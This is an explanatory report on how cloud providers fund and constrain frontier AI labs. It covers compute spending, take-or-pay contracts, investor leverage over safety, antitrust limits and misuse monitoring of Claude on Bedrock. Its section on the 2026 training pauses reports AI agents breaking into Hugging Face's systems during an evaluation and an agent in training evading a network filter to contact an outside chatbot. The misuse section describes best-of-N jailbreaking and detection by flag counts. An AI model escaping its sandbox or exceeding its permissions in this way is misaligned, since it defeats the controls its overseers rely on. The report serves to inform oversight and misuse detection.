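If the two labs owe about 45 per cent of the hyperscalers' backlog and put two-thirds of their computing into research, about 30 per cent of the backlog will fund frontier research and training. The rest will fund inference and ordinary cloud services, such as databases. The research share may fall as the labs gain customers, though Anthropic's rose in a year when its revenue grew fourteenfold.

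#### Why inference also pays for training

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion of its revenue left after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That covered the $5.9 billion it spent on training, research and internal use, and left almost $5 billion for salaries and other costs. A year earlier it had only about $20 million left before paying for training and research, so investors had to fund nearly all of that work.

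A cloud provider therefore helps fund frontier training even when it rents out machines only for routine work. When the insurer buys a claim summary from Claude on Bedrock, part of the price goes to Anthropic, which can spend it on training the next Claude.

The same chips can also serve customers at busy times and train models at quieter ones. Anthropic, for example, describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Reinforcement learning is itself largely inference, because the model has to produce many attempts for a program to score.

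When chips are scarce, serving customers competes with training for them. A surge in demand can therefore slow a lab's research this month, although the revenue can pay for more research next year.

### Could the labs get computing elsewhere?

Labs already rent computing capacity from other companies. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at its Colossus data centres, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

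Investment firms can also finance chips directly. Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's custom AI chips (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. As of June, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips for use outside AWS by the end of 2027. Oracle (2026) expects some customers to supply their own hardware for its data centres.

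Anthropic now has money to spend, too. It has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is a lot for a lab, but it would cover only about seven months of Amazon's capital spending.

The hyperscalers mattered more when the labs were poorer. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, and few lenders would have financed gigawatts of capacity against that revenue. The hyperscalers had other profitable businesses, so they could order chips and power before anyone knew whether the labs could pay. They can still borrow on a scale that labs would struggle to match. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

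Other suppliers may also cost more. Jassy said that cloud providers that get their capacity from neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) have operating margins about 35 percentage points lower than providers with long leases on data centres. He has an interest in saying so, but neoclouds do have to make a profit of their own.

How much the hyperscalers speed up the labs depends on how much of their computing the labs could have replaced. If computing grows fourfold a year, the delays would be:

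| Share of computing that labs could replace | Delay without the hyperscalers |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 2.5 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 25% | 12 months |

These delays are only in the growth of computing power, and better algorithms would make up some of the difference. Nobody knows the true share. Anthropic's recent deals suggest it is higher than it was in 2023, but many of the alternatives still depend on a hyperscaler. The $36 billion deal, for example, uses Google's chips.

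### Do power and memory chips limit the effect?

If factories can make only a fixed number of memory chips this year, a cloud provider that buys more leaves fewer for everyone else. Its purchases then affect who has computing power more than how much there is in total.

Amazon raised its 2026 capex plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips were in short supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations*. Some of the extra $20 billion therefore probably reflects higher prices for the same machines.

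The number of AI chips Amazon adds each year has also grown more slowly than its spending. Amazon says it installs one about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. In April it said it had received more than 2.1 million over the previous 12 months, so the increase is about 7 per cent at most, while its capital spending is rising by 72 per cent. This comparison understates the growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work and some of the money pays for buildings that will receive their chips later.

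Power and construction cause delays too. In September Oracle sent a force majeure notice over a data-centre campus in New Mexico, invoking a contract clause on events outside a company's control. The notice lets Oracle postpone payments if the project stalls or fails to open in 2028. 聯合新聞網 also reports late power supplies in Wisconsin and opposition from residents in Michigan.

Even so, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in the quarter to August 2026. It plans to add 7 gigawatts by the end of May 2028, or about 1 gigawatt a quarter, which is not much more than it delivers now.

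The limits also loosen over time, partly because of the hyperscalers' own orders. Chipmakers and power companies have more reason to expand when a customer commits years ahead, and Jassy says Amazon has planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters. The hyperscalers mostly influence who gets the chips within a single year, but over several years their orders can lead factories to make more.

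### Does the supplier's motive matter?

Amazon says that OpenAI will use the promised 2 gigawatts for its frontier models and that Anthropic will use Trainium chips for training as well as for serving customers. Jassy's belief that several models will share the market does not slow down either lab's training, because a chip trains a model equally well whatever its owner hopes to gain.

A provider's motive matters more when machines are scarce and the provider has to decide who gets them. Google, for example, needs capacity for Gemini as well as for Anthropic. A provider that expects its profits to come from routine inference might keep more capacity for ordinary businesses and buy chips that run models cheaply but are less suited to training them.

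A company's motive for building data centres can also determine when it stops. Oracle is building to earn a return on its contracts. It expects capital spending to fall in the year to May 2029, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing through its 2030 financial year, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. A company racing to build the best model would find it harder to set a date for spending less.

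### The training pauses of 2026

A lab does not have to use new computing power for training right away. In August and September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training for safety reasons.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

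On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference that involved tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protections against theft of the weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

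These decisions show that more computing power does not automatically speed up progress. But most of the pauses of known length lasted only weeks, and the machines could do other work in the meantime. Anthropic could not meet demand, and in the same quarter as its August pause it bought expensive computing power at short notice. If computing power doubles every six months, a one-month delay is equivalent to having about 11 per cent less computing power.

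Longer pauses would be harder for a lab to make alone. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

#### Do take-or-pay contracts make pausing costlier?

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $269 billion on these terms.

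Suppose a lab's training run needs $1 billion of computing a month, and the lab pauses it for one month. If the lab pays only for what it uses, the pause adds nothing to its computing bill. Under a take-or-pay contract, it pays $1 billion for the idle month and then pays for an extra month to finish the run. If it earns $400 million by using the idle machines to serve customers, the pause costs $600 million, plus any revenue lost by releasing the model late.

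In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 billion a month on training, research and internal use. If its computing bill grew to $103 billion a year and the same share went to this work, it would spend about $5.7 billion a month on it. Stopping all of that work for a month would then waste more than five times as much money as in 2026, unless the machines could be used for something else.

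Take-or-pay contracts make pausing training more expensive, but mainly when computing is plentiful. During a shortage, a lab can give the machines to waiting customers. Once the hyperscalers build enough capacity to end the shortage, more of the machines will stand idle during a pause, giving the lab a stronger financial reason to restart training.

Take-or-pay has the opposite effect on the cloud provider. The provider receives the minimum payment even if the lab stops training, so it has less reason to object to a pause than if the lab paid by use.

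Some contracts are easier to leave. Either side can end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in fees. Giving notice would save nothing if the pause lasted less than three months. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end its minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic's own decision to pause training for safety would not meet that condition. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell what a long pause would cost it.

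## Does investing in several rival labs weaken a cloud's say over their safety?

AI labs get much of their money and computing power from the same few cloud companies. A cloud company could ask for safety measures in return, for example by withholding money until a lab has finished testing a model. Its power to insist depends partly on how easily the lab could get money and computing power elsewhere.

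Anthropic has taken money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it depends less on any one of them. Amazon and Microsoft have each backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither cloud depends on a single lab.

### Who has invested in whom

| Investor and lab | Paid | Promised or optional | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $11.6 billion by September 2025 | $13 billion in total | About 27% in October 2025 |
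| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion at the start | $35 billion more, on conditions | Unclear |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $13 billion | Up to $20 billion more | 14.7% |
| Google in Anthropic | At least $22 billion | $10–20 billion more | 13.7% |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Unclear | Up to $5 billion, pledged in November 2025 | Unclear |

The OpenAI rows come from the companies' own announcements and reports. Anthropic's percentages describe its ownership just after it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. They come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic priced the shares at $83. The sale raised more than $107 billion, the most ever, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That total includes $26 billion from a private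 sale to seven technology companies, among them Google and Microsoft. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists all seven.

Amazon and Google bought most of their stakes through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Both exchanged some of their notes before the sale. Amazon would own 23.8 per cent if it exchanged the rest, but it is subject to a 12 per cent ownership cap that it "has elected not to waive". Its 14.7 per cent stake already exceeds the cap, so the cap presumably counts shares differently.

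NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes both a $20 billion option for Amazon to invest more and $15 billion of Amazon financing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit facility and a separate option to invest $5 billion. The $20 billion is therefore probably the $15 billion facility plus the $5 billion option, in which case adding the $15 billion to the $20 billion would count the facility twice.

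Reports also disagree about when Google paid $10 billion of its total investment in Anthropic. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) dates the payment to 2024, while Fortune (2026) dates it to April 2026, as the first part of a pledge of up to $40 billion. Fortune's date is more likely, because in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission found only $2.55 billion of publicly reported investment by Google.

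That figure is from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. FTC staff found that labs had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud, and called this "circular spending". At that time Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud and $3 billion to Google's. Anthropic has now promised Amazon at least $110 billion, more than three times everything Amazon has paid or offered to invest in it.

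### Votes and board seats

Amazon and Google cannot vote on how Anthropic is run, because their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. These shares generally become ordinary voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Amazon has no board seat or board observer, so it has no formal way to delay or speed up a release.

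Microsoft had more access to OpenAI. One person sat on both companies' boards for over three years, until 2023. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer at OpenAI's board meetings, but gave up that seat in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership. OpenAI was to keep sharing information with Microsoft and to hold regular meetings for "stronger collaboration across safety and security".

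The FTC also found that at least one cloud had a right to be consulted and that at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Redactions hide which clouds these were. Such rights let an investor object to a risky release but not stop it.

#### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI did create one body specifically for safety. Their Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, was meant to review the most capable models before either company released them.

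In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had reviewed it. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, after the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described it. Microsoft first denied that the tests used GPT-4, then confirmed that they included results from an early version. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his directors the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

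There is no public record of the board stopping a release. In the Indian case, the cloud company avoided the review, and it had an obvious commercial reason because it wanted Bing to compete with Google.

#### The crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did.

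Within three days, Nadella offered Altman and his colleagues jobs in a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Nadella said at the time that Microsoft could make such an offer because, if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft had a licence to the technology, the computers to run it and jobs for the staff. Together these gave it more influence than a board seat would have.

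Microsoft used that influence to help reverse a decision by directors who were supposed to be able to overrule investors. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. But Hagey's account suggests that what he said about the safety board was one reason the directors had lost trust in him.

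### Further funding

An investor that pays in instalments can refuse to pay the next one. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus, under which Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. NDTV Profit writes that Anthropic must reach the capacity milestones, whereas Cape Fear Advisors writes that the money becomes available as Amazon delivers the machines. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, Amazon cannot use the milestones to demand much from Anthropic.

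None of the published conditions is a safety test. Anthropic redacted many details, such as the revenue targets and chip prices, but companies may withhold only information they consider immaterial to investors. A right to stop $30 billion over a failed safety test would be hard to call immaterial.

Revenue targets can even discourage caution. Suppose a lab is $500 million short of a revenue target that would release $10 billion in investment, and a new model would make up the difference this quarter. Another month of testing could delay both the investment and the sales.

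Anthropic also needs these investors' money less than it did. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, and the share sale brought the company about $105 billion more before fees. Amazon's remaining $20 billion is less than a tenth of that total. Anthropic's computing contracts are expensive enough that it could come to need these investors more again, but it can now sell more shares, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that it would like to borrow at some point.

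No cloud company is publicly known to have withheld money from a lab over safety.

### Computing supply

Suppose a lab uses 8 gigawatts of computing power and a cloud that supplies 2 of them withdraws. The lab immediately loses a quarter of its computing power. If rival clouds replace 1.5 gigawatts within a year, the lab ends the year 0.5 gigawatts short, a loss of about 6 per cent. If the withdrawing cloud had supplied all 8 gigawatts and rivals still replaced only 1.5, the lab would end the year 6.5 gigawatts short, a loss of about 81 per cent.

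| Supplied by the cloud that withdraws | Loss at once | Loss after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 25% | 6% |
| 4 GW | 50% | 31% |
| 6 GW | 75% | 56% |
| 8 GW | 100% | 81% |

If a lab's computing power normally grows fourfold a year, losing 6 per cent of it sets the lab back by about two weeks, and losing 81 per cent sets it back by more than 14 months. A cloud that supplies a quarter of a lab's machines can therefore interrupt its work but can do little to change its long-term plans.

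Rivals may not be able to replace 1.5 gigawatts in a year during a shortage. Oracle, which is building quickly, plans to add only about 1 gigawatt a quarter for all its customers. If rivals could replace only 0.5 gigawatts, the lab with four equal suppliers would still be 19 per cent short after a year.

A lab can also depend on some of its investors much more than others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and have announced roughly 7 gigawatts of computing capacity for it, of which Amazon would supply about 5. If Amazon withdrew and its rivals replaced 1.5 gigawatts, Anthropic would lose half its computing capacity. That estimate is probably too high, because the figures cover different years and Anthropic has other suppliers, including SpaceX.

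Switching off the machines would probably also be a material breach of Amazon's contract with Anthropic, unless the contract lets Amazon suspend service for safety reasons. After such a breach, Anthropic could take its remaining spending elsewhere.

No cloud is publicly known to have cut a lab's computing supply, or threatened to, because of a safety concern. The labs themselves decided on the training pauses of August and September 2026.

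#### What the cloud would lose

When a lab leaves, the cloud can be left with 2 gigawatts of machines that the lab was using and no customer for them. One cloud told its executives not to worry much about this, according to internal documents quoted by the FTC. The cloud expected at least to recover what it had spent on building if its partner ran out of money, and it could rent the machines to others or use them itself.

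Suppose the cloud has 10 gigawatts in total and finds new customers for 1.5 of the 2 gigawatts within a year. Only 5 per cent of its capacity is then idle. During a shortage, it might find customers for all 2. Finding new customers would take longer for machines designed around one customer, such as those at Amazon's Rainier data-centre campus, which is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models.

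Owning part of a lab gives a cloud a reason not to use its strongest form of pressure, withdrawal, because it could lose investment value as well as revenue. At the offer price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $158 billion. If Amazon's withdrawal cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, the stake would lose about $32 billion, nearly three times the average of $11 billion a year that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. The stake's value also affects Amazon's reported profits. Fortune reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

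A cloud that invests in several rival labs stands to lose less money by threatening one of them. If Anthropic's customers switched to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Amazon would keep the hosting income and its OpenAI shares might rise. However, a lab with several suppliers has less to fear from such a threat.

### Distribution

A cloud can refuse to list a model or offer it only to selected customers. Either would matter to Anthropic, because clouds bring in nearly half its revenue. In 2025, nearly all of those sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

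Selling its models through several clouds protects a lab in the same way as renting computing power from several. Suppose each of three clouds brings in 16 per cent of a lab's revenue and one stops listing the lab's model. If three-quarters of the affected spending moves to another cloud or to the lab's own service, the lab loses only 4 per cent of its revenue.

Clouds have used this form of leverage for safety. The Verge reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had offered xAI's Grok 4 to only a few customers and was holding back a wider release because the model had done badly in Microsoft's safety tests. In July, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available in late September. Microsoft was not known to own any of xAI, so it did not need an investment to delay the release.

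Contracts can also affect when labs release models. The FTC found that one partnership effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, a restriction the cloud wanted so it could compete for customers. A cloud that hadn't finished its safety checks could in principle use the same term to make the lab wait, but the term also puts pressure on the cloud to finish quickly.

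Amazon and Google combine these roles, which gives them more influence over Anthropic than any one contract suggests. PitchBook (2026) points out that a pullback by either company would affect both Anthropic's revenue and its ownership. Anthropic warns investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute".

### Would one powerful patron be better?

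A lab that gets nearly all its money and computing power from one company has to listen to it. If that company concluded that a model was dangerous, it could stop the work quickly, and governments would know which company to contact. When a lab has three suppliers, each may assume that another is checking, and the lab can ask another if one refuses.

But the patron also wants models to sell, and it can use the same power to demand an early launch. A lab with other suppliers can refuse more easily. For example, Anthropic can hold a model back for more testing even if Amazon wants it for its next conference, because Amazon cannot threaten to cut off all of Anthropic's computing power.

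OpenAI's history better supports the case for several backers. For years Microsoft was both its exclusive cloud provider and by far its largest investor. Microsoft is not publicly known to have used that position to make OpenAI slow down. It tested a model without the agreed review, and it helped undo a decision by a board meant to be independent of investors. When the exclusivity ended, OpenAI lost little that had protected it. Still, Microsoft may have raised concerns in private, and it never faced an emergency serious enough to show whether it would have cut OpenAI off.

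### When one investor owns part of several labs

Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds shares in competing companies. Such an investor cares about the companies' combined profits, so it can care more about safety than any one of them does.

Suppose a safety measure would cost Lab A $6 million. It would save A an expected $4 million by making an accident less likely, and would save its rival, Lab B, the same amount, because an accident at one lab makes customers and regulators distrust both. A would lose $2 million, so it would decline. An investor that owns 10 per cent of each lab would lose $200,000 on A and gain $400,000 on B, so it would want A to adopt the measure.

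The result depends on how much of each lab the investor owns. In this example, the investor wants Lab A to adopt the measure only if its percentage stake in Lab B is more than half its stake in Lab A. Microsoft owns much more of OpenAI than of Anthropic, so it would want Anthropic to adopt such a measure but would not want OpenAI to.

Google's position is different again because it owns all of Gemini. If Google paid $6 million for the measure, it would save $4 million directly and gain about $550,000 through its 13.7 per cent stake in Anthropic. The total, about $4.55 million, would still be less than the cost.

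A rule that applied to both labs would solve this. Each would pay $6 million and save $8 million, $4 million from its own measure and $4 million from its rival's, so both labs and their shareholders would gain. But each lab would gain even more if only its rival followed the rule, which gives it a reason to cheat that an investor with equal stakes in both labs doesn't have.

A cloud that invests in several rival labs also has less reason to want them to race. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, two labs each spent 25 trying to win. An investor with 10 per cent of both receives 5 after that spending, whichever lab wins. If each lab spent only 5, the investor would receive 9.

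#### The limits set by competition law

Common owners may also benefit if their companies compete less on price. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent on the average route. Other economists, using similar data, found no such effect.

It is also unclear how shareholders would bring this about. Amazon and Google can't vote on Anthropic's prices or its safety rules. They would have to rely on private conversations or on their power as suppliers, and competition law restricts both.

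The US Clayton Act prohibits share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, but an investor that uses its shares to influence rival companies may lose the exemption. The Act also limits when one person can serve on the boards of two competitors.

An investor that asked OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together, even with good intentions, could face a lawsuit like the one Texas and other states brought in 2024 against the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states claimed that the fund managers had used their shares in rival coal companies to push those companies to produce less, partly in pursuit of climate goals. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

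Agreements between competitors fall under the Sherman Act, and safety is not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

Companies can still cooperate on safety. An open standards body could publish a common test for dangerous abilities, and labs could warn each other about newly discovered faults, without agreeing on prices or output. An agreement to delay releases would be much riskier legally.

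An agreement among clouds to stop supplying a particular lab would also risk antitrust claims, and having several suppliers would no longer protect the lab. In the 8-gigawatt example, if all four clouds withdrew together, nobody would be left to replace the machines. A government could order such a cut-off itself, if it had the legal power, or could protect the companies from antitrust claims. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers that kind of protection so they could coordinate deliveries during the pandemic.

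## Who can detect misuse when a lab's model runs in another company's cloud?

Hosting splits the knowledge needed to detect misuse between the lab and the cloud provider. A lab knows which tricks have got past its model's refusals, but when the model runs in Amazon Bedrock, AWS has the traffic and knows who pays for the account.

Until June 2026, AWS used automated checks to detect misuse on Bedrock and stored no prompts. Anthropic then decided that its most capable models needed more than this, and the terms changed several times over the next six months.

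### Why one request is often not enough

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy that took effect on 9 June 2026, gives this, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, as an example of misuse that is visible only across multiple requests.

Stolen credentials are another example. If a thief uses the insurer's credentials, each request has a valid signature and may look like ordinary work by the insurer's programmers. The requests look strange only to someone who knows that the account was used for a year to summarise claims and is now being used to ask about the insurer's own network.

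Tracking each account over many requests can make attackers much easier to detect. Suppose a classifier, a program that estimates whether a text is harmful, flags 1 in 100 requests from ordinary customers and 1 in 10 from attackers. A cloud has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to attackers. If every account sends one request, the classifier flags about 10 attackers and about 10,000 ordinary customers, far too many for anyone to investigate. After 100 requests each, about 55 of the attackers have at least ten flags, and probably none of the ordinary customers do.

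Real customers are harder to classify than this. A security company that tests its own software might set off warnings all day, and someone may have to read its requests to tell it from an attacker.

A reviewer can count warnings from a record of the warnings alone, but needs the text to judge what they mean. The reviewer also needs the text to detect misuse that sets off no warning, such as requests for the forty harmless-looking pieces of code that together lock a hospital's files.

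### How the terms for Claude Fable 5 changed

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The latest arrangement for Fable, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), keeps the records in storage that the customer controls.

| Stage on Bedrock | Who stores prompts and answers | Who runs the automated checks | Who reads flagged content | Who can suspend a customer |
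|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Fable 5 (AWS page of 3 June 2026) | Nobody | AWS | Nobody | AWS |
| Launch, 9–12 June | Disputed between AWS and Anthropic; 30 days | Anthropic, and presumably AWS | Anthropic | AWS |
| AWS review (AWS page of 4 November) | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Temporary exception for eligible customers, September to December | Nobody | Presumably AWS, without a stored record | Nobody | AWS |
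| EFS, in public beta from 23 November | The customer | AWS, using Anthropic's software | The customer | AWS |

The last column is the same in every row because the customer's account is with AWS. Anthropic writes in *Covered Models*, a page from 24 November, that its own enforcement systems also apply to all traffic on every cloud, but it doesn't explain there how it would suspend a single Bedrock customer. It can ask AWS to withdraw a whole model, as it did with Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with a US export-control directive.

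#### Before June: automated checks and no storage

The 3 June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the company's checks as fully automated. Classifiers labelled prompts and answers by type of harm and level of confidence, and AWS looked for recurring problems in the results. AWS could send the classifier statistics to the model's lab, but it did not store or share the prompts or answers. Anthropic might therefore have learned that Bedrock's classifiers were flagging one type of harm more often, but it could not have read the flagged prompts.

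If AWS suspected a violation, it could email the customer to ask about it. A customer that did not reply or would not comply could lose access to Bedrock. Nobody at AWS could check the customer's explanation against the prompts it had sent.

#### 9 June: Anthropic asks for the data

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept data from its other customers, but on Bedrock it affected everyone who wanted the model.

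By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had flagged the content or was legally required to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

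InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that to use Fable 5, Bedrock's customers had to turn on provider_data_share, the only setting the model accepted. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote that data from Bedrock would stay in AWS. Securosis suggested that both could be right if the data stayed on AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. The location made little difference to a customer that had promised to keep its data away from model developers.

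### Why customers objected

An insurer that sends 10,000 claims a day would have 300,000 of them in storage at any time. Someone could steal them, or a court could demand them. In 2025 the court in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

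The new terms also created legal work. Anthropic gained access to the insurer's records, so the insurer would have to amend contracts and add Anthropic to its list of companies that handle customer data. A hospital whose agreement let AWS process health records might need a second agreement with Anthropic. A German user quoted by InfoQ called the change "a deal breaker".

European customers also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies. This objection was weaker, because AWS is American and the Act already applied to it. But the new terms added a second company that could receive such a demand, and gave both companies data they could be made to hand over.

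Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI benchmarks, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic. The retention rule therefore deprived the public of some independent testing.

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers, concerned about customers' data and confidential information, studied the data retention terms. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives.

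At the same time, Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to customers through Foundry and its programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and praising the model's "strong safeguards". This was awkward but not quite contradictory. Microsoft's lawyers were worried about who would read the data, and a customer with less sensitive data could reasonably accept the terms.

### AWS takes over storage and review

AWS later took over the work that Anthropic had claimed at launch. AWS wrote in the 4 November version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page that it kept all traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and checked it with automated classifiers. AWS employees could read flagged traffic, and AWS did not share stored data with Anthropic.

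Some labs make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models, according to the 23 November version of AWS's *Data retention*. On that date, the condition applied to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

A customer agrees to it through a retention mode, which sets the most that AWS may do with its data:

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| none | No storage |
| default | Storage by AWS if the model requires it, but no human review |
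| aws_review | Storage by AWS, and human review by AWS if the lab requires it |
| provider_data_share | The same as aws_review in practice, since AWS no longer shares content with labs |

The mode sets only what storage is allowed, and the model determines whether any happens. Claude Opus 4.8 needs no storage, so AWS keeps none of its traffic even in aws_review mode. Fable 5 does not run in the first two modes. The insurer could therefore keep its claims assistant on Opus 4.8 in a project set to "none" and let its programmers use Fable 5 in a separate project set to "aws_review". It has to repeat account settings in each AWS region, and it can impose a rule that stops its staff from choosing a more permissive mode.

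For most customers, this removed the objection about Anthropic. But a bank that could not let outsiders read its clients' legal papers still had a problem, because AWS's reviewers were outsiders too.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened it to eligible customers on 23 November. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or unpublished financial information, and they already have staff cleared to read it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers objected only to who would do the review.

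On Bedrock, the insurer provides storage in its own AWS account and encrypts it with its own keys. Its prompts and Claude's answers are kept there for 30 days, and AWS promptly deletes its temporary copies. AWS periodically runs Anthropic's software over the stored data to look for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

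If it finds one, it creates a Safety Case, a report that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the conversations involved, but includes none of their text. The insurer's security staff review those conversations and report back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data behind it, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

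It isn't clear how the insurer's staff read the conversations. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that EFS stores its safety records in a protected format that the customer's employees cannot read directly. The staff presumably have to find the same conversations in the insurer's own logs.

EFS also gives customers less secrecy than "zero data retention" suggests. The software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, wherever the text is stored. The insurer relies on a promise that no person at Anthropic or AWS can see the decrypted text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in early September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed the criteria it uses to decide that an activity is unsafe.

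#### The months without a record

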